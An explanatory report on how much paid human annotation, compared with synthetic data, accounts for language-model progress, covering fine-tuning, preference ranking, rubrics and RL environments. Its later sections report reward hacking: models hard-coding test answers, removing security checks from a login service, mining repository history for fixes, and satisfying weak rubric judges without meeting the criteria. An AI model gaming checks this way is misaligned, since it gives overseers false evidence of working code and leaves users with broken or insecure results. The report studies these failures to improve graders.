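# Does paid human data labelling explain recent gains in language models, and how does it compare with synthetic data?

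## How a language model is built, and where paid human work enters

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models from huge amounts of text, images and code. They also pay people, called annotators, to create training material by writing sample answers, ranking the model's outputs, writing marking schemes and designing practice tasks. Annotators range from casual workers paid per accepted item to doctors and lawyers paid by the hour.

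People disagree about how much recent progress depends on their work. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel says in the introduction to his interview *Ryan Greenblatt* that human expert data underlie most AI progress today. Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the growth in expert data has been a minor cause. He gives more credit to better knowledge of what to train on and to the work AI systems now do in building their successors.

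### The stages of training

A new language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, initially set at random. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a training program feeds the network a stretch of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the program adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any document and has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and programming, but it is a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with more questions.

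The text comes largely from the web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, alongside pages from OpenAI's own crawler and material from partners. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, gives the same size range and also lists physical texts that the company acquired. People wrote much of this text for readers, customers or colleagues, and no AI company commissioned it. At this stage, AI companies mostly pay their own engineers, who decide what to keep. Greenblatt thinks that very little of the improvement in pre-training data since 2019 came from experts typing up new text. Patel thinks the experts' contribution was somewhat larger.

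Mid-training continues the same exercise on a smaller, selected and often synthetic dataset aimed at particular skills, such as mathematics or coding. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) counts learning how to do mid-training among the very few recent algorithmic advances with a large effect, but adds that it depends vitally on the datasets. Models write much of this material. OpenAI reports using specialised models to generate examples in domains, languages and formats where training data are scarce, though it does not say which training stage uses them. Paid workers could also write seed examples or check the output, but how often they do is hard to tell from outside.

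The stages after pre-training are called post-training. They turn a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks. Most paid human work enters during these stages. Google (2026) makes the same division in its summary for Gemini, listing web documents, code and media under pre-training, and instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human preferences under post-training.

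Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests, pairs each with a good answer, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The model is still learning to predict the next token, but every document now shows a request followed by a good answer. When the first chat assistants appeared, people had to write those answers because no model wrote well enough. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, answers from stronger models are now better than what most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

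Experts are still useful where the existing data show a result but not the work behind it. Forethought is a research organisation, and its paper *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of financial models built in spreadsheets. A training set may contain many finished spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building one step by step. Forethought calls this a gap in coverage, which neither more finished spreadsheets nor cleaner copies would close. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to demonstrate the missing steps.

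In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying answers. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore find solutions that nobody wrote down for it, but the results depend on where the scores come from.

One source of training feedback is human preference. Annotators compare two outputs and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. It can then score far more outputs than any workforce could read. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical report accompanying their release, Anthropic says the jobs it gives crowd workers include preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

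The score can also come from an automatic check. A program runs tests on a piece of code, compares a final answer with the key, or verifies a proof. Any paid work happens beforehand, when someone writes the task, the tests, or a whole simulated workplace (an RL environment), such as a code repository with a bug in it. Increasingly, models write parts of these too. For work that no test can score, such as a medical consultation, a model can grade the attempt against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a doctor may have drafted.

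Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, suggest thinking of a training item at this stage as a bundle containing a problem, the model's behaviour, the feedback on that behaviour, and a record of where each part came from. This helps trace human labour, because a person may have supplied the problem or the feedback while a machine supplied everything else.

When training ends, the numbers in the network stop changing. Customers use the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions, retries and helper agents. Greenblatt explains that when someone asks Anthropic's Mythos to understand a very large code base, it launches many sub-agents that read the code and report back. The harness can improve the result a great deal without adding any training data.

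People's use of a model produces data for the next one. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on users' settings, and Anthropic may train on the chats and coding sessions of users who allow it. These users provide human judgement without being paid, so their contribution is hard to place in an argument about paid data.

### Human-made, synthetic and curated data

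In this report, human-made data are training items for which a paid person supplied the content or the judgement. An ordinary web page does not count, even though a person wrote it. Synthetic data are items that a model wrote, altered or labelled. Curated data are existing items that a person or a program picked from a larger pool. Real training items often fit more than one of these definitions.

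Suppose a model drafts a 900-word answer about a lease, and a lawyer strikes out one wrong clause and writes the correct one. Nearly all the words are synthetic, but nearly all the value may be human, because the correction is the only part the model did not produce unaided. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models faces a similar problem in its index of company transparency. Under the rules in its *Google Transparency Report*, a developer that has people rank a model's outputs is both having humans annotate data and using models to generate it. The lawyer's item seems to belong under both headings too, so the human share of the data depends on whether one counts words, hours or corrections.

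The imbalance is far greater in reinforcement learning. Suppose an engineer writes a 300-word programming task with a set of tests, and the model attempts it a thousand times at 2,000 words an attempt, producing two million words. The model can't learn from the synthetic attempts or the human-made task alone, because training depends on using the tests to tell good attempts from bad ones. In some systems the model invents the tasks too. Li and colleagues point out that these systems still need curation. The curation then comes from whatever decides which attempts count, such as an answer key, a code interpreter or a majority vote among the attempts.

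Unlike the other kinds of training data, filtered web text can improve enormously without any paid expert. OpenWebText, a standard public collection in 2019, consisted of about 9 billion tokens from pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. A recent collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering, in which a classifier (a small model that sorts items into classes) predicts which pages will make a model better. The result is better called "curated" than "synthetic", because although a model labelled the pages, the new model is trained only on the pages themselves.

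Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on data collections from different years and reported, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, that better collections had saved more computing power than better model designs. Most of those collections were selections from the same Common Crawl, and the experiment included no expert-made data. It therefore supports the claim that data matter but does not show whether paid human data do.

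People disagree about whether choosing better training text counts as progress in algorithms or in data. Greenblatt would call the move from OpenWebText to a later filtered collection an algorithmic improvement, because researchers can find it by running experiments on their own machines. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Either way, the gain comes from researchers getting better at choosing text, and it isn't evidence for the importance of annotators.

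### Three meanings of "explains"

The claim that human data explain the progress of language models can mean that the progress would vanish without human data (necessity), that a definite share of it, say 60%, is due to human data (share), or that models got better because companies bought more human data (growth).

An input can be necessary for a product without explaining why output grew. Suppose a bakery buys a second oven and sells twice as much bread as the year before. It needs yeast to make any loaves, and its yeast order doubles along with sales, but the second oven caused the increase. If the owner had bought twice the yeast and kept the single oven, the extra yeast would have gone stale. An outsider who saw only the yeast invoices and the sales figures could easily conclude that the extra yeast caused the growth.

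The share of a model's improvement due to any one input is hard to calculate, because the inputs tend to multiply each other's effects. Suppose better data alone would make training three times as efficient, more efficient algorithms alone would make it twice as efficient, and the two together make it six times as efficient. Efficiency rises from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. If the data is added first, it raises efficiency from 1 to 3, which is 2 of the 5, or 40%. If it is added second, it raises efficiency from 2 to 6, which is 4 of the 5, or 80%. Researchers can avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The data's share is then log 3 divided by log 6, about 61%, in either order. But this works only if each factor is the same with or without the other. If better data helps only a model that is already large, the share still depends on the order unless researchers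 adopt some further convention.

Much of the disagreement between Patel and Greenblatt arises because Patel is discussing whether human experts were needed, while Greenblatt is discussing how much the growth in expert data has mattered. Patel argues that making GPT-3.5 a better programmer in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts. Greenblatt claims that removing the last two doublings of expert data, which make up three quarters of the present amount, would not make a huge difference. That is a bold claim, but it could be true even if Patel is right about 2022. Neither claim is an estimate of the share of recent gains that came from expert data.

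The three meanings also call for different tests. Testing necessity requires an experiment that removes human-made data entirely, while testing growth requires one that varies the amount and holds everything else constant. Most announcements of new models include neither. A company may describe its training method in detail but say little about the tasks, the source of the sample answers or the graders, and Li and colleagues warn against crediting the method merely because it is the part that was disclosed.

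### What the companies disclose

A leading lab could probably answer much of this question from its own records by comparing training runs that used more and less expert data. Outsiders can't see those records because labs treat them as trade secrets. Lambert notes that labs regard human preference data in particular as a competitive moat, even though academic experiments find synthetic preferences about as good. Lawsuits over scraped text may also make labs reluctant to disclose details.

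The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary need not reveal trade secrets. Providers give the amount of data in broad bands, and the top band for text covers anything above 10 trillion tokens. The form they fill in is meant chiefly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It has headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data, but none for paid annotation.

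So paid human work appears, if at all, under "other sources". There, OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that it worked with "experienced professionals" on material representing real knowledge work, but it gives no quantities. Under the same heading for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions only the physical texts. It mentions preference data elsewhere in its summary but doesn't say who expressed the preferences.

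A group at Trinity College Dublin grades these public summaries of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists GPT-6 Astra with a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 with a C. The A grades go to small open projects such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The group found 80 summaries and could not find another 46 that it believes the law requires. California has its own disclosure law, which has not obviously done better. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston thinks that Anthropic and its peers are not taking that law seriously.

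Researchers can inspect the data only for open projects, which are not at the frontier. For the strongest models, outsiders have to reason from experiments on smaller or more open systems, the companies' spending, and what people close to the companies are willing to say.

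## Written answers, rankings and marking schemes made by annotators

Annotators make three main products for post-training: written answers, rankings of a model's outputs, and rubrics. Each enters training through a different formula.

### Written answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give an annotator's reply to a request such as "explain this clause in my lease". Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which here is

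$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where x is the request, y_t is the token at position t in the annotator's reply, and p is the probability the model gives that token after reading everything before it. Suppose the reply has only three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41. Most of it comes from the second token. Raising that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 would cut the loss to 1.71.

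This loss measures how far the model's predictions are from one person's exact wording. If the model tends to give an equally good explanation in other words, training still pushes it towards the annotator's words. The loss also gives no extra weight to factual errors, so getting a date wrong counts no more than failing to predict an unusual adverb. The training data contains no bad answers marked as bad.

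Strong models now write better than most annotators, so people often supply only the step a model gets wrong. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by the research engineer circe, describes a friend, R, who did this for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. R posed a maths question with a single final answer, and a model that was given the answer tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. R marked the first wrong line and wrote the correct step, and the model tried again from there. Three or four corrections were usually enough. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), written for The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that other annotators write out every step themselves, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud.

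### Rankings and InstructGPT

Ranking answers is quicker than writing them, and many people who couldn't write a good sonnet can tell which of two is better. The model that learns to predict annotators' choices, known as a reward model, gives each answer a single score, r. For each pair of answers, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the gap is 1, which gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the gap would be −1 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the two scores towards the opposite order. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, because the loss depends only on the gap.

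During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers, and developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model has drifted too far from its fine-tuned version. Without this penalty, the language model can learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

OpenAI used both written answers and rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000. They ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or very roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in all. For the reinforcement learning, OpenAI used another 31,000 customer prompts, without human labels.

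Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A second group of annotators, who had made none of the training data, had similar preferences. Both groups were judging how well the model did what a customer asked. But the training made the model worse on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI had to mix ordinary pre-training text back into the training to recover most of the loss.

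In the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both versions did slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on the contractors' written answers, probably because the public collections contained mostly classification and short questions, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. The kind of example mattered more than the number, and OpenAI knew which kind to collect partly because customers had already sent in real requests. This is good evidence that a modest amount of paid human work was very useful for turning GPT-3 into an assistant, but it is not much evidence about what 400 contractors would have added.

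The workforce has since grown much larger. Cox obtained internal documents on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), and some of these projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Models now do much of the comparing, but hundreds of people on one project still read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, checking among other things that they aren't too flattering.

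### Why rubrics spread

Rankings show which answers people like, which may not be the correct ones. A model can learn to praise the user's question more easily than it can learn to check facts against reliable sources. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) describes how AI companies looked for a more detailed signal after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had become very good at mathematics and programming through trial and error. A program can check the results in those fields, but it can't check in the same way whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. So the companies began paying lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write criteria for good work that were detailed enough for a second model, called a judge, to apply.

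Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. In one example, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns credit for advising them to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

The judge usually decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula combines the decisions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

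$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, negative if the criterion describes a fault, and g_k is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit to pay for repainting, and a model replies: "Faded paint after three years is ordinary wear, so your landlord usually can't charge you for it. Write to him and ask for an itemised list of deductions. If he still won't pay, take him to small claims court under the Fair Deposits Act 1994." The model has made up the Act. A lawyer's rubric might mark the reply like this:

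| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that landlords usually can't charge for ordinary wear | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains that the deadline for returning a deposit depends on where the tenant lives | 4 | No | 0 |
| Advises asking in writing for an itemised list of deductions | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Mentions small claims court | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Cites a law that does not exist | −6 | Yes | 0 |

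The reply earns 10 of 20 possible points, so its score is 0.50. Without the invented Act, it would score 0.80. An empty reply would score 0.30 because it cites no invented Act.

In reinforcement learning, a reply's score matters only relative to the scores of other attempts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had the model make 16 attempts at each prompt. If the attempts at the tenant's question averaged 0.60, training would make the reply above less likely and the version without the fake law more likely.

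Most of the human work happens before training starts. Suppose the lawyer spends an hour on the rubric and the model makes 16 attempts in each of five passes through the prompts. The judge then marks 80 attempts in one training run. If the lab reuses the rubric in 50 runs, counting small trial runs and later models, the judge marks 4,000. At three minutes each, the lawyer would need 200 hours to mark them. Real rubrics can take much longer than an hour. People who work on them told The Verge that it isn't unusual to spend ten hours or more refining one, and at ten hours, each hour of work would cover only 400 attempts. The judge can be very cheap to run. *Autorubric* (2026) puts the cost of judging an entire small training run, on 402 prompts, at about 12 dollars.

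Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics tailored to each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. Labs therefore can't use one rubric for everything, which helps explain the size of their orders. People in the data industry, who sell rubrics, say a lab may buy tens or hundreds of thousands of them for one training run.

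Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at Scale AI, also compared rubrics with written answers. They trained a small model for medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts that they had held back. It scored 20.4% after fine-tuning on experts' answers and 34.8% after reinforcement learning with doctors' rubrics. During the reinforcement learning, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall mark, which did better in their tests than adding up fixed weights. The gap probably overstates the advantage of rubrics somewhat, because HealthBench is itself marked with rubrics and the second model had been trained for that kind of marking.

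Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics under which a maths solution loses marks for false steps even when its final answer is correct.

### One item from a writer at Mercor

Annotators often make more than one of these products in a single task. Dzieza follows a writer he calls Katya, who took a job with the data company Mercor after AI had automated much of the content marketing work she had hoped to do. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera, and she installed monitoring software on her computer, then joined a project where hundreds of people were already working.

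Each item began with a prompt that someone might give a chatbot. The writer then wrote the ideal reply and a detailed checklist, or rubric, of the criteria that made it ideal. This took several hours. Other workers then reviewed the item, and some people in this industry are employed solely to grade other people's rubrics. A developer could use the ideal reply for supervised fine-tuning and the rubric for reinforcement learning, but Katya never learned who the client was or what it did with either.

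Two days after Katya started, Mercor paused the project. A few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. Katya moved to a second project, rating conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, and then to a third that resembled the first. This time she also had to find prompts the model would fail on, in the same amount of time and for lower pay.

Her experience seems to be common. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay excerpted by Longreads, writes that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. Such cancellations make it harder for outsiders to judge the effect of paid data, since some of the work that companies pay for may never train a model. Demand for the work still continues. In November 2026 the science journalist Horgan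 (2026), in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, published a recruiting email from Mercor seeking people to write prompts and reference answers and to grade model output.

### Where the work goes wrong

**Disagreement.** The InstructGPT annotators had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions, but they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. When annotators disagree about two answers, the reward model learns to score them closer together. If three in four prefer answer A, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.1 higher than the other answer, which corresponds to a 75% chance that the next annotator will prefer A. The reward model therefore learns how popular an answer is. If the fourth annotator rejected A because only they noticed that it recommended a dangerous dose, A still scores higher, and their vote only narrows the gap.

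**Careless and hostile raters.** One contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The arithmetic supports this doubt. If a tenth of the raters in the same three-to-one split choose at random, the gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.97. If that tenth always picks the worse answer, the gap shrinks to 0.73, still in favour of the better answer. A rubric is more vulnerable to a careless or hostile annotator, because one person may write it and the judge then applies any mistake to every attempt, which is a good reason to pay for the layers of review.

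**Pasted model output.** When contractors use AI to do their work, the client pays for something it could have generated itself and often doesn't get the independent check it wanted. Contractors do this partly because they are short of time. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose target time for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots for prompts that chatbots would fail on, and then asked another chatbot to make the results sound more human. Data companies forbid this, and two of Cox's sources knew of people who had lost their jobs over it. It is hard to catch, because reviewers have to rely on signs such as repetitive wording and work finished too fast. The instructions Cox obtained forbid them to use AI detectors, because these are unreliable, or to tell a contractor what made them suspicious.

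**Tasks that are too easy.** Outlier paid R nothing for a question that the model answered correctly without much trouble, even if he had spent an hour looking for a hard one. The rule is harsh, but easy questions are of little use in training. If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, or all 16 fail, they get the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. Li and colleagues therefore describe difficulty as dependent on both the task and the model. A problem may be too hard for a weak model, useful for a better one and too easy for the next. Human-made tasks thus become less useful as models improve, and labs that keep training this way have to replace them with harder ones. Some of the growth in spending on annotators may therefore be a result of progress, which makes it weaker evidence that the spending caused the progress.

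**Judges can reward the wrong things.** Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained small models on medical and science questions, using either a cheap, weak judge or a stronger one. A panel of three frontier models then checked the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how much of the model's newly won credit was for criteria that all three panel models said it had not met. On medical questions with the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. The model was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without satisfying the criteria. In about a third of the bad decisions, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for an answer that met only one. With the lease rubric, that would mean giving full credit for "ask for a list" when the criterion also requires "in writing".

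The stronger judge made far fewer such mistakes, but the model trained with it still got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to avoiding errors and other faults, which are much harder to list in full.

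The HealthBench rubrics, written by doctors, are less lopsided than those model-written ones, but 76% of their weight still rewards answers for including things. Rubrics don't always make answers longer, however. In *Autorubric*'s experiment, which used expert-checked criteria for following instructions, answers became a third shorter while the number with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

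## Tasks with automatic graders: human work in reinforcement learning

When a program can score the attempts, a model can practise thousands of times without anyone reading the results. It practises in an RL environment, which has a starting state and a set of actions the model can take. Each task adds a prompt and a grader. People in the industry use "environment" and "task" loosely, and companies often sell the two together.

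### A coding task and an office task

Here are two invented tasks:

| Part | Coding task | Office task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A program that lists the files in a folder, without the code that skips hidden files | Copies of an email and a calendar application, filled with made-up staff, messages and meetings |
| Actions | Read files, edit them, run commands | Click, type, scroll |
| Prompt | Leave hidden files out of the list unless the user asks for them | Move Thursday's budget meeting to a time when Priya is free |
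| Grader | Tests that run the finished program both ways | A comparison of the database before and after |

The coding task resembles those that Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) made for the Chinese company Xiaomi in *CodeMidas*. They deleted working features from open-source projects and had a model rebuild them. The model sees the prompt and the rest of the project but not the tests, and it scores 1 if its code passes and 0 if not. The tests should check only what the prompt specifies. For example, they can require a certain type of error but not a certain wording of the error message. Ye and colleagues accepted a task only if its tests failed in both runs on the project without the feature and passed in all four runs on the original.

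The office task follows the design used at Microsoft Research in *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Every attempt in a real email account would send real messages that nobody could undo, so the model trains on a copy. The lab owns the copy's database, so the grader can check that the meeting has moved instead of relying on the model's report. A second model makes the final comparison, using only the actual and expected changes to the database. It can ignore harmless extra changes, such as a star on an email.

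The wording of a prompt can affect an agent's success as much as the software does. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that agents using a practice calendar built by the data company Turing succeeded about 90% of the time when prompts gave each calendar's exact identifier, and about 40% of the time when prompts described the calendars in ordinary language.

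Traditionally, people build everything in the table. Software engineers usually build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). The model produces the attempts, including all the commands, dead ends and corrections. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, which sells the human part of this work, says in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that this kind of training is itself "a bet on synthetic data". He has a point, since the model generates the attempts it is trained on.

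### How scores become training

Many labs turn the scores into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at one task, and the grader scores each of them. The training program then calculates an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

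Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. The program raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative advantage. It also limits how much the model can change in one update.

Suppose the model tries the hidden-files task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. A pointless step in a successful attempt also gets +1.73, because the grader checks only the result. But pointless steps also occur in failed attempts, so their effects tend to cancel out over many tasks.

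If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all the attempts fail or nearly all succeed. A single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about +7.9. Ye et al. and Pandya et al. both leave out the division.

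### Pass rates and worn-out tasks

In early 2026 Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment startups and AI labs what makes a good task, and published the answers in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Under the formula for advantages, a group of attempts at a hard task gives the lab something to reinforce only if at least one attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 2% and n = 64, this is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. With p = 0.1%, only about 6% of groups contain a success, and the lab wastes the computing time spent on the others. Larger groups help with hard tasks. With only eight attempts per group, a task with a 2% success rate would produce a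 success in about 15% of groups.

A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that such a task was acceptable only if another annotator had solved it without seeing the answer.

Developers set different limits on task difficulty in practice. Foody looks for tasks that a model fails at first but solves once or twice in 16 attempts. Pandya and colleagues gave their starting model four attempts at each task and kept the tasks it solved one, two or three times. This filter takes little compute, but it would discard about 92% of the tasks that the model solves 2% of the time, even though a lab that trains with groups of 64 attempts per task could use them.

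The model's success rate on a task may rise from 5% to 70% during training. One person told Barber and Denain that at about that point you might discard the task and move on to something harder. The model can still learn from a task at 70%, since a group of 64 attempts will almost certainly include some failures, but the computing time is probably better used on a task it usually fails. By 99%, about half of all groups of 64 contain no failures. Meanwhile, some tasks that started at 0% have become useful, which is why buyers want a spread of difficulty.

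The software around a task stays useful for longer than the task itself. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, and Kourabi and Patel report that labs buy copies of websites once and reuse them for later models. Coding environments more often contain a single task, because setting up another repository is fairly cheap. So the work labs have to keep buying or automating is mostly writing new tasks and graders.

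### What environment builders and buyers report

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people on calls and got written answers from nine more. They quote the respondents anonymously and don't count how many held each view. Many respondents sell environments, so they have reason to think environments are important, but less reason to exaggerate how hard good ones are to make.

Mathematics and programming tasks came first because their results are easy to check. One interviewee thought mathematics work might now be shrinking, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them doesn't carry over as well to other skills. Programming remains a major source of demand, and the tasks are becoming more like an engineer's job, with a code editor and a list of issues. The big growth is in what the industry calls enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, building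 pivot tables and updating customer records. One founder expected these to "explode" during 2026.

Labs use environments for supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, by collecting successful attempts and using them as training examples. One founder said that labs behind the frontier prefer this because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Sellers often can't tell which use a customer has in mind, so a lab's spending on environments isn't a reliable measure of how much reinforcement learning it does.

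Interviewees talked mostly about quality control when asked what limits production. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about how to motivate contractors and make sure they weren't just using language models. Another complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let a model code the site and don't check it properly. If they are right, a lab can't double its supply of good tasks just by paying for twice as many hours.

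### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

The interviewees' main concern about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a model may search the web for the solution, or it may find the programmers' bug fix in the repository's later history if the task's builder left that history in place. One founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to close such loopholes.

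Cheating on the grader is most harmful on hard tasks. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts pass by cheating. If the model solves the task honestly half the time, about 4% of its passing attempts are cheats. If it solves the task honestly only 2% of the time, half of them are, and training reinforces the cheating as much as the honest work. Hard tasks, which labs want most, therefore need the most careful graders.

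Such errors do get into training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests, taken from the data behind an open coding agent. About 6.9% were wrong fixes, or between 6.4% and 10.5% depending on which model reviewed them. One checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a hard-coded table. Another removed the security checks from a login service. In a second public training set, the rate was 5.4%. No person labelled these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

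Checking the graders takes considerable labour. According to Rajan, the maintainers of the coding test SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480. Rajan then tested a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and found that 23 would still accept a wrong fix from a model trying to cheat.

A better grader doesn't fully solve the problem. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time, compared with 76–82% for the weak one, but training still exploited some of the strong judge's mistakes. It is less clear how much harm this does. Rajan cites one experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed the final score by only 0.2 points. Longer tasks offer more ways to cheat, so I don't expect that result to hold everywhere.

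### The case for expensive tasks

Mechanize builds RL environments and sells them to leading AI labs, and its founders made the best-known case for paying more for them. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) argues that early chatbots needed to learn only the basics, which casual workers paid a few dollars an hour could teach. Models now fail at long projects, such as keeping a large computer system running when parts of it break. The founders think that only specialists working full time for months can build environments for practising such work, and that these specialists' knowledge is now the bottleneck.

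They also compare two older systems, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code, and the main difference was the training data. This is a good argument that data matter, but it doesn't support paying specialists, because GPT-3 learned mostly from text that people had written for reasons other than training models.

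A month later, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) added a calculation in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed that an attempt would soon use 500,000 tokens, at 15 dollars per million, with 64 attempts per task. That comes to 480 dollars each time a lab trains on the task, or 2,400 dollars if it uses the task in five training runs. Saving money on the task itself makes little sense when a lab spends that much on computing. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from cheap, automatically generated ones.

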